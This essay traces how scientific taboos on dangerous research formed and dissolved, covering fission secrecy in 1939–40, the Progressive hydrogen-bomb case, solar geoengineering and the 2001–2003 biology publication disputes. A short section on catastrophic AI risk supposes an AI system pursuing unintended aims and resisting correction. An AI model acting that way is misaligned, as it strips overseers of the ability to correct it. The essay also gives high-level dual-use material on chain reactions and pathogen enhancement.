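# How scientific taboos on discussing dangerous interventions form and dissolve

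## What a scientific taboo is and how to recognize one

A scientific taboo is an unwritten rule against studying or discussing a subject. Scientists enforce it by disapproving of colleagues who break it, without any law behind it. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, objected to one such taboo in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*. He proposed research into cooling the Earth with reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and wrote that work of this kind "should not be tabooed".

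That phrase suggests that Crutzen believed his colleagues could have done this research but were holding back for some reason other than finding it dull or too hard. He appealed to fellow scientists, not legislators, so he can hardly have meant a legal ban. But he offered no evidence of a taboo. He named nobody who had suffered for working on the idea, and he cited discussions of it going back to 1977. Ten years later, in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, Lawrence and Crutzen (2016) put the word "taboo" in quotation marks and described it as something people had perceived.

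People who know the field remember its past differently. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a 2026 set of recollections, the climate modeller Govindasamy Bala recalls that talking about geoengineering was taboo in those days. In the same collection, the political scientist Ina Möller points out that advisers to the US president suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans as early as 1965, and that the US National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to such schemes. It is therefore unclear whether there was a taboo or most scientists were just not interested.

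### Taboo, self-censorship, secrecy and moratorium

Researchers curious about extrasensory perception face a taboo. No law stops them from studying it, but they hear horror stories about colleagues who tried and learn that the subject ends careers. This example comes from *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011), an interview study of 41 researchers, mostly at leading American universities, about the questions they avoid.

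A person self-censors by withholding a result or opinion they are legally free to publish. Descartes, living safely in the Dutch Republic, withheld *The World* after he heard how the Church had punished Galileo. A taboo makes many people censor themselves, but a scientist can also do so out of private conscience, even when no group rule exists.

Secrecy means withholding information when the law or an employer requires it and can punish disclosure. For example, an engineer at an American weapons laboratory can go to prison for publishing a warhead design.

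A moratorium is an open, agreed halt to a kind of work, and everyone remains free to discuss that work. In 1974 molecular biologists publicly called off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to argue about the terms for resuming. A moratorium may not reduce discussion of its subject. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounted to a moratorium on climate engineering. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014) found that the yearly number of papers on reflecting sunlight kept rising from 2010 until 2013, when the count ended.

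Written rules can become unwritten ones, because some researchers never submit a study that they expect an ethics board to turn down. Unwritten rules also seem to constrain researchers more. CBS News reported in 2005, when the first interview results came out, that half of the 41 interviewees felt constrained by formal limits and that even more felt constrained by unspoken ones. The sample is small, and fewer than half of the people whom Kempner and colleagues approached took part, so the ranking of the two kinds of limit is more reliable than the proportions.

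### Recipes, options and warnings

Scientists may stay silent about how to build something, about the mere fact that something could be done, or about the possible dangers of their own work. People who argue about whether scientists should "speak out" often have different kinds of silence in mind.

Withholding a method makes sense when it is the one thing that people who would misuse it lack. Even critics of censorship tend to accept this. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) argues for far more openness in general, but allows that restraint may be reasonable where publication raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic. Withholding also prevents colleagues from checking the work or using it to build defences, and it does so for no benefit if a rival laboratory publishes the same result a month later.

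Hiding an option does little to stop anyone who can carry it out. Crutzen's essay gives a rough recipe (lift sulphur compounds with balloons or artillery guns and burn them), but a government that could afford the $25–50 billion he estimated would have had little need of his help. The usual reason for silence is the moral hazard argument, which holds that discussing a fallback weakens the effort to prevent the problem. But if silence means that nobody studies the fallback, nobody finds out what it does to rainfall or the ozone layer until some government wants to use it in a hurry.

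Withholding a warning is the hardest kind of silence to defend because it often protects the people who stay silent. Clark and colleagues distinguish the wish to protect third parties from the wish to protect one's own reputation. A physicist who withholds a bomb measurement can claim to be protecting third parties. A researcher who keeps quiet about a suspicion that the whole field is heading for disaster is more likely to be protecting the field from ridicule or lost funding, and outsiders lose the chance to prepare. Warnings also carry risks, since a false alarm can discredit the next one and a vivid warning can show the wrong people where to look.

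An announcement can be of more than one kind. In August 1945 the world learned that an atomic bomb works. The news revealed an option without giving a recipe, but it also showed every other government that its own bomb programme could succeed.

### Telling a taboo from a lack of interest

Most subjects that scientists ignore are ones they find boring. Four signs point to a taboo instead, and each of them can mislead.

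The clearest sign of a taboo is that people are punished for speaking. A drug and alcohol researcher told Kempner and colleagues that Americans hardly ever study controlled drinking for alcoholics any more, though researchers in other countries do so all the time. The researcher said that those who tried it in the United States had received bad publicity and lost their funding, and that some had left the field. In a national survey of US faculty that Clark and colleagues summarize, 34 percent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Ridicule is a milder penalty. The physicist David Keith opened a talk on geoengineering by joking that his audience might be forgiven for thinking someone had "let the lunatics out of the asylum", though this shows only that he expected such a reaction.

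Counting penalties can miss a taboo, because if everyone obeys it, there is nobody to punish. Among the 41 interviewees, the most common constraint was simply the anticipation of a sanction. About 42 percent said their own work had been a target of public censure, according to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, but the interviewees held posts in prestigious departments, so the sample excluded anyone whom a controversy had driven out of research.

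A gap between private and public views is better evidence of a taboo, when it is available. *The Emergent Politics of Geoengineering* (Möller, 2019) describes geoengineering in the 1990s as an idea that scientists sometimes mentioned in conference corridors but few would write about openly. Lack of interest does not explain that difference. Surveys find similar gaps elsewhere. Among 468 American psychology professors, those who believed a taboo conclusion was true censored themselves more, so the views their colleagues heard in public leaned towards rejecting it.

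Surveys can also exaggerate a taboo. In the faculty survey, 91 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, and a figure that high must include a lot of ordinary tact. Much of this research also concerns findings about race and sex, where the fear is that findings will insult people rather than help them do harm. Historians usually learn about corridor talk from people's memories, and people remember having had doubts more readily once doubting is respectable. The gap also disappears if scientists absorb a taboo so deeply that the forbidden questions never occur to them, and Kempner and colleagues concede that nobody can report such questions in an interview.

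Another sign of a taboo is that scientists leave an argument unanswered. They will usually explain why they think a claim is false, but if they think it improper, they ignore it or reply that raising it does harm. Cox and Jeffery (2009), in *Engineering the climate*, urged climate scientists to take geoengineering seriously. In the press summary, *Time to lift the geoengineering taboo* (2009), they blamed the lack of debate mainly on a fear that debating geoengineering would imply an alternative to cutting emissions. The fear may be well founded, but it has no bearing on whether the particles would cool the planet. Crutzen did get answers, in six critical commentaries published alongside his essay. Gavin (2006), in *Geo-engineering in vogue…*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, called this arrangement unusual.

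An unanswered paper is weak evidence of a taboo by itself, though. Al-Gharbi (2023) points out that the vast majority of published research has few readers and fewer citations, and that ignoring a paper is not censoring it. There must also be clear evidence that colleagues noticed the argument and still didn't respond.

The opposite mistake is to take every rebuttal at face value. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which ethics boards received research proposals that were identical except for whose mistreatment they would test. The boards more often rejected the proposals about discrimination against white men, giving respectable reasons, such as a small sample, that they did not apply to the matching proposals. Outside an experiment, there is no matching proposal to compare, so an author whose paper deserved rejection can sincerely believe it was rejected because of a taboo.

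The last sign is a jump in interest once somebody speaks openly about the subject. Oldham and colleagues found 16 publications on reflecting sunlight from 1990 to 2007, and 15 in 2008 alone. Möller calculates that between 1991 and 2013 the literature on geoengineering grew more than six times as fast as the literature on climate change, so growing worry about the climate cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers seem to have been interested earlier but held back.

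A jump in publications is weaker evidence of a lifted taboo than it first appears. Publications on all kinds of climate engineering rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, but most of the increase concerned removing carbon dioxide from the air, which Crutzen had not proposed. Belter and Seidel (2013), in *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research*, counted 750 articles from 1988 to 2011, about 56 percent of them from 2008 or later, and declined to say what caused the rise. Roughly 30 percent of their articles were editorials, letters, news items and similar pieces, against 8 to 15 percent in related disciplines, so part of the growth was discussion of whether to do the research. New money or a fashionable label can produce the same rise where there was no taboo. A jump is also visible only afterwards, so it can't help identify a taboo that still holds. A topic may also still seem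 taboo after publications have risen. In September 2009, *Physics World* introduced Cox and Jeffery's article by calling geoengineering "something of a taboo topic" for climate scientists.

On this evidence, geoengineering was probably taboo before 2006. The corridor talk is the strongest evidence, and the record of actual penalties is the weakest. Kempner and colleagues concluded that scientists create and enforce forbidden knowledge locally, specialty by specialty, so the government reports that Möller lists do not refute the taboo. Presidential advisers could discuss reflective particles in 1965, while climate scientists a generation later kept the idea out of their journals.

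### The four technologies

A fission chain reaction drives both nuclear reactors and atomic bombs. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If each fission sets off *k* others on average, then after *n* generations there are *k*ⁿ fissions for each original one. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, and a reactor holds *k* at exactly 1. If *k* is 2, eighty generations are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium in around a millionth of a second. That is why the number of neutrons per fission was such a sensitive measurement in 1939.

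Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is routine laboratory biology. The dispute is over a small set of experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. In these experiments, researchers edit the pathogen's genes or pass it from one animal to the next so that the variants that spread best take over. They do this to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. The research is called dual-use because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. The altered pathogen could also escape from the lab.

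Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight, chiefly with particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes show that this can work. Mount Pinatubo threw up about 10 million tonnes of sulphur in 1991, which formed fine reflective droplets, and the Earth's surface was on average 0.5 °C cooler the following year. Crutzen estimated from that eruption that each million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere offsets 0.75 watts of warming per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so offsetting it would take about 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur, continually replenished because the particles fall out within a year or two. Crutzen thought it an advantage that the process could be stopped at short notice, but Möller sees stopping as the danger because the carbon dioxide would still be there and the warming it causes would no longer be offset.

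Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or the permanent loss of human control. People might use a powerful system to do enormous harm, for example by designing a weapon, or the system might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction. The second could happen because developers train these systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. No such catastrophe has happened, so the case for concern rests on argument and on the behaviour of weaker systems.

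### Five silences

The dates below are approximate wherever the silence was informal. Scientists still dispute whether the COVID-19 case was a taboo or a justified dismissal of a weak hypothesis.

| Case | What went unsaid | By whom | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission (recipe) | Measurements bearing on whether a bomb was possible | Physicists, mainly in the United States and Britain | 1940 to 1945, after a failed attempt in 1939; wartime secrecy soon replaced voluntary restraint | The bombing of Hiroshima and an official US account of the project, August 1945; bomb designs stayed secret |
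| H5N1 bird flu (recipe) | The mutations that let the virus spread between ferrets | Two research teams and two journals, at the request of a US advisory board | December 2011 to mid-2012 | The board changed its advice and the journals printed both papers |
| Solar geoengineering (option) | That people could cool the Earth on purpose | Most climate scientists | At least the 1990s to about 2006 | Crutzen's essay, on top of interest that was already growing |
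| Catastrophic AI risk (warning) | That success in the field could end in disaster | Most AI researchers, with some early exceptions | Until about 2022 or 2023 | Sudden progress in language models and public warnings from senior researchers |
| COVID-19 laboratory origin (warning; contested) | That the virus might have come from a laboratory | Many virologists, editors and journalists | Early 2020 to spring 2021 | An open letter from scientists and a US intelligence review, May 2021 |

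## Withholding a recipe: nuclear fission and bomb designs

The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep chain reactions secret before anyone knew how to start one. In 1933 he fled the Nazis to England and began to wonder whether neutrons could start a chain reaction in some element. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

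### The failed pact of 1939

In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if a splitting nucleus gave off enough neutrons. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just arrived from Fascist Italy. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi called the possibility remote and, when pressed, put it at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the danger down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst.

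On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to try the same experiment. He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results but had reached no conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. Szilard later remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if neutrons were detected, but the surviving letter is much more tentative. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea.

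Both groups found the neutrons in March. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published at once in *Nature*. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal to hold the papers. When he heard about the French article, he wanted to publish everything. Szilard replied that the French had revealed only that fission releases neutrons, and that the number per fission was still unpublished. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

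While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to build an international agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Halban, an old friend. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to prove who had discovered what and when, but the editors would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that was working on the same problem.

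Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, went along without much faith in the plan. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought military experts would find out anything important anyway. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission* that Bohr told colleagues in Princeton in April that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country".

The French rejected the plan, cabling in early April that it was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard answered that the report concerned a harmless side effect, a few neutrons that come out seconds after the fission. Joliot cabled back that he would publish. In a letter of 19 April he explained that other laboratories were working on the question and that newspapers had already described where it might lead. He accepted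 an agreement in principle, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of the research.

Joliot wrote that these were his only reasons, but years later his group recalled several more, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. The group thought a bomb was many years away but power stations were much closer, and it feared that it would not get money to develop the stations if somebody else published first. This concern was practical, since the group was soon taking out patents and bargaining with a Belgian mining company for uranium, as Weart told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018). The plan also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

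Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that a physicist there knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. The physicist knew because Szilard had told him in confidence.

The French estimate, 3.5 neutrons per fission, appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. It was too high (the true value is about 2.5), but Badash and colleagues trace three quick reactions to the paper. Two days after publication, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 29 April, a government conference in Germany decided to gather all the uranium in the country. British officials began trying to secure Belgian uranium the same week.

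Even if the French had kept quiet, the pact could have hidden much less than Szilard hoped, because the possibility of a bomb was already public knowledge. American newspapers were writing about uranium bombs, and at the end of April physicists at a meeting in Washington argued in front of reporters about how much of the landscape an explosion would destroy. French silence would have kept officials from learning the number that persuaded them to take a bomb seriously, but probably only until another laboratory measured it.

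### The committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld a paper in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He threatened to publish it unless the government asked him not to and acted on the research. When he pressed a government committee for a policy on secrecy that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they saw fit.

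So Szilard went on persuading people one at a time. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, agreed to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Fermi and Anderson had just measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and when Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner agreed to delay publication. On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley physicists reported the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. The two had not connected their work with bombs, so they had not thought to ask anyone before publishing.

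That spring Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a better method to the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Journals would send doubtful papers to a committee before printing them. According to the official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, editors forwarded papers to Breit, who circulated them to the members of a subcommittee on uranium and then told the editors whether to publish. Taking part was voluntary. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* records that 237 journals, in every field related to defence, were cooperating within a year.

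The war had changed people's minds. As the German army overran France, Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The war had also largely met Joliot's condition. The European laboratories most likely to publish first had stopped publishing, so an American who held back a result was less likely to lose the credit for it.

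Breit's method was also easier to carry out. Szilard had needed the consent of every laboratory, while Breit needed only the editors, who saw every paper, including those by authors who didn't know their work was dangerous. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Young physicists had the most to lose from silence, and Szilard had even suggested paying them extra. Breit's standing helped too, since he had just joined the Academy. In an AIP interview, *Gregory Breit* (1975), he recalled that he left Szilard off the list of people to consult because there was some prejudice against him.

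The physicists still got credit for the work they withheld. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941, but the *Physical Review* did not print them until April 1946. Seaborg and a co-author, Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. The committee did most of its work early on, because most American physicists were soon working on war projects and hardly anyone was left to submit papers.

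### Whether the silence mattered

The strongest argument that secrecy made a difference concerns Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon, the one that made him lose his temper. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and the two candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but in January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that it absorbs too many. The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, still attributes the German decision to Bothe's error.

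Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They found that the Americans and the Germans both used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, so both overestimated how many it absorbs. Bothe put the absorption at 7.5 and the American bomb project put it at 4.9, on a scale where the modern value is about 3.2. Bothe's graphite also contained more impurities than any Fermi considered, so Bothe was right that the graphite available to him would not work. The journal's summary, *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (EPJ H, 2025), adds that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging, and that the Americans succeeded because they found a purer raw material later that year.

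Withholding the American figure probably made little difference, though the figure could still have helped the Germans. It would have suggested to Bothe that the problem was his sample rather than carbon itself, giving him a reason to look for better graphite. But Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the impurities in the same graphite himself a few months later. Bothe apparently never heard of this directly, but Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a better scattering value, he would have arrived at 5.0, almost exactly the American number. Germany would then still have had to find pure graphite in wartime, build a reactor and pay for a bomb programme, and in 1942 its leaders decided against an effort on that scale.

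Turner's paper on plutonium was closer to a recipe, but delaying its publication did not keep the idea from the Germans either. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave the German army a very similar suggestion in July 1940.

Silence could also reveal that research was continuing in secret. In April 1940 Szilard drafted letters asking Joliot to reconsider, and mentioned reports that Germany was preventing publications on uranium and doing the work in secret. Germany's secrecy had become an argument for withholding American research too. The Americans did little to hide that they were withholding papers. TIME reported that the Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

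In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a library in Voronezh to see whether anyone abroad had responded to the discovery. Nobody had, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the United States was building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Stalin approved a small one that autumn. It is unclear how much the letter influenced him, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941. But Flerov knew nothing of those reports and correctly inferred the American project from the journals alone. To prevent this, the Americans would have had to keep well-known physicists publishing harmless papers on fission, and most of those physicists were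 busy with war work.

### From voluntary silence to law

The US government broke the silence itself three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when it issued the Smyth Report, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) explains that officials wanted to satisfy the curiosity of physicists and journalists and to show the project's scientists how much they could safely say. Smyth was deliberately vague about the weapons' design and barely mentioned plutonium's chemistry.

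After the war, scientists were unsure which rules still bound them. In March 1946 Tate was ready to print 18 papers and letters that their authors had withheld during the war, and that he had held back out of concern about Germany. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) recounts the replies he received when he asked for advice. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would only harm research, but wanted to check in every possible way because of what he called "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification, replied that the authors owned their papers and that the law did not oblige anyone to ask permission, but that a prudent editor would ask anyway in case something in them violated the Espionage Act. Many of the papers came out that April.

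In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had declassified it. The maximum penalty for mishandling such data was death. Earlier secrecy rules had applied to what government employees produced. The new definition did not specify where the data came from, so on a common reading, a private citizen who worked out a weapon design at home had created a state secret.

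In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, held seminars on how it worked. The group, five faculty members and four graduate students led by William Stephens, used the Smyth Report and papers from before the war. They wanted to show that secrecy was futile because any competent physicist could work out the same things. They turned their notes into a book, and one chapter described a method used in the Nagasaki bomb that the Smyth Report had left out.

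Their publisher's reviewers warned that parts of the book were probably classified. The group held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, immediately saw that officials could not ask the group to remove a passage without confirming that it was correct. He recommended saying nothing. Instead, his superiors sent an official to Philadelphia, who accused the physicists of having seen secret reports. Stephens answered that one of the details that had raised suspicion, a figure, came from the *New York Times*, and that another, the name of the method, was in the dictionary.

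The group eventually removed the section. The matter took a long time to settle, partly because 30 or 40 copies of the draft were in circulation and the publisher had lost the list of who had them. The book appeared in late 1948, and hardly anyone noticed it. One of the former graduate students later had to account for it at a security hearing.

The group's experiment only partly supports their argument. William Parsons, a naval officer who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, suspected that they had tested their guesses in conversation with former Los Alamos physicists, watching for a reaction. Even if they had not, naming a method is far easier than making it work. But removing the section kept nothing from the Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained the design in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy.

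For the next thirty years nobody could tell how much of the silence was due to the law and how much to restraint. Government scientists faced clear penalties. For everyone else the law was untested, and the government mostly followed Bradbury's advice and made no comment. Wellerstein found no significant challenge in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s several students designed bombs from published information to argue for better protection of the material bombs require, and all agreed to censor themselves. Outside the laboratories, the system depended on people choosing not to test it, some because they agreed that designs were dangerous and others because they feared prison or losing a security clearance.

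### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, defied the secrecy around bomb designs. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, in which he claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy declared the article restricted data and asked a federal court to block its publication.

The government argued that such information was secret wherever it came from. It said that even if every fact in the article was public, Morland had put the facts together in a way that could help other countries build the weapon sooner. The magazine replied that he had used open sources and that the Constitution protects the press from censorship before publication. It also argued that citizens cannot judge nuclear policy if officials may classify whatever they like, and that no article could supply the industry needed to build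 a hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, supported the government in an affidavit, while several scientists at the government's own Argonne laboratory supported the magazine.

In March the judge granted a temporary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. The appeal judges doubted that something Morland had pieced together from available information could be a secret. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same material. The government dropped the suit the next day, saying there was no longer anything to protect. Dropping the suit also avoided a ruling that might have struck down the government's power over privately created data. *The Progressive*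 published the article in November.

Morland had no way to prove that his account was right, but the suit gave the article authority because foreign weapons designers could see that the Department of Energy thought it worth going to court over.

Nobody has publicly traced any country's hydrogen bomb to the article, but this is weak evidence that it helped no one, since weapons programmes do not publish what they read. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. China took less than three years after its first fission test and France more than eight, partly because French physicists were slow to find a workable design. Not knowing the design can therefore delay a country by years, even if it already has fission bombs. Since 1979 only India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2016 and 2017, have announced hydrogen bomb tests, and outside experts have questioned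 the Indian test and the first North Korean one. Both countries first had to produce the nuclear material and master fission weapons, which took far longer than any time the article could have saved them. The article may have saved some later programme a little time, but there is no sign of the rapid spread that the judge feared.

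## Withholding methods in the life sciences: the publication disputes of 2001 to 2012

No law like the Atomic Energy Act required biologists to keep dangerous discoveries secret. Physicists had worked on weapons continuously since the Second World War, but few American biologists knew much about weapons work after the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. This comparison comes from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its committee chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. A presidential directive of 1985 left the results of basic research unrestricted unless the government classified them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, an article on dual-use research, points out that this left no option between open publication and classification, and that classifying work done in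 an open laboratory was impractical.

From 2003, biologists tried to set up something like the committee that Gregory Breit had run for physicists in 1940. Their job was harder because the life sciences had well over 10,000 journals worldwide and researchers abroad were still publishing.

### Three disputed papers

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published an Australian study of mousepox, a virus that is harmless to people. Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues had been looking for a way to make wild mice infertile, but their altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the study raised the fear that somebody could make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine.

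According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study*, before publishing, the researchers consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of their research agency asked the Australian government, which found no breach of the treaty banning biological weapons and did not object. The journal's reviewers raised no concerns either. The alarm came from *New Scientist*, which ran a story to coincide with the paper. Jackson thought the story sensational. After the uproar, the agency stopped giving interviews about the work.

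Some critics said the journal should have cut the methods section or refused the paper. Others objected to the experiment itself. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that another group at the same institution thought the result so predictable that nobody should have tried to produce it. The Australian government allowed publication mainly because another laboratory might otherwise make something similar in a contagious virus without realizing the danger.

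The Fink committee defended the paper by arguing that its techniques were already in print, so omitting them would have hidden little, and that scientists needed to know what it had found. These arguments are compatible because the new information was in the result. Virologists knew how to alter a virus in this way, but they did not know that the altered virus would kill vaccinated animals. The paper revealed more about what was possible than about how to do it, and an editor could not have hidden that by cutting the methods section.

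In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to people in the United States. Officials said the culprit was most likely an American microbiologist. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, this raised doubts about whether scientists could be trusted. The public was therefore much more nervous when the next disputed paper appeared.

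In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence, without starting from natural virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Poliovirus* (2002) describes the reactions. Craig Venter, a pioneer of human genome sequencing, called it irresponsible to make a synthetic human pathogen. Other scientists said the demonstration served no purpose because nearly everyone in the field already believed it possible. Wimmer replied that people had talked about the possibility without taking it seriously. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, argued that the public debate justified his decision to publish.

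Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution, *H. Res. 514* (2002), criticizing *Science* for printing a "blueprint" for terrorists. It did not pass, but it made one good argument, that the researchers could have proved the principle with a harmless virus that infects bacteria. Venter's group later assembled such a virus, and reported that it had commissioned an independent ethical review before attempting anything larger. Wimmer's team had only talked informally with colleagues, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Poliovirus Case Study*. *Science* had also decided, partly for lack of space, not to print a longer discussion of the work's implications.

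Poliovirus would make a poor weapon, since most Americans are vaccinated and few infected people develop symptoms. Its sequence had been public since 1981, and the Fink committee judged that Wimmer's laborious method gave a terrorist no advantage. The more serious worry was that somebody might one day make smallpox this way, because the only known stocks are under guard in Russia and the United States. The Congressional Research Service considered smallpox far harder to make than poliovirus with the technology of 2002.

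Also in 2002, Ariella Rosengard and her colleagues published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) comparing a smallpox protein with a related protein from the mild virus used to vaccinate against smallpox. The smallpox protein was far better at disabling part of the human immune system, which might help explain why one virus kills people and the other protects them. A National Academies committee acknowledged that this paper might seem more worrying than the other two because it hinted at how to make a mild virus more harmful. According to a commentary on the paper, however, an altered vaccine virus was very unlikely to become nearly as deadly as smallpox. The committee added that other researchers could now look for drugs or vaccines that block the protein.

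### The editors' agreement and the Fink report

In January 2003 journal editors, scientists and government officials met in Washington to discuss what to do. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, later recalled in a talk to the government's biosecurity advisers, *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (Campbell, 2005), that the officials came from agencies including the FBI and the CIA. He said they wanted scientists to address the problem themselves and were not asking for new restrictions, but "potential action by Congress loomed large".

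The *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* appeared in February 2003 with 32 signatories, including Wimmer and Rosengard. They agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but they could not define it. If an editor concluded that a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefits, they said, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. They also insisted that papers include enough detail for others to repeat the work, so an editor could follow one of their principles only by giving up another.

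Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* (2003) that some observers saw the agreement as an attempt to head off heavy-handed regulation. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained that it lacked a definition, and the Public Library of Science, an open-access publisher, opposed all censorship. Richard Meyer of the US Centers for Disease Control, however, wanted journals to restrict key details.

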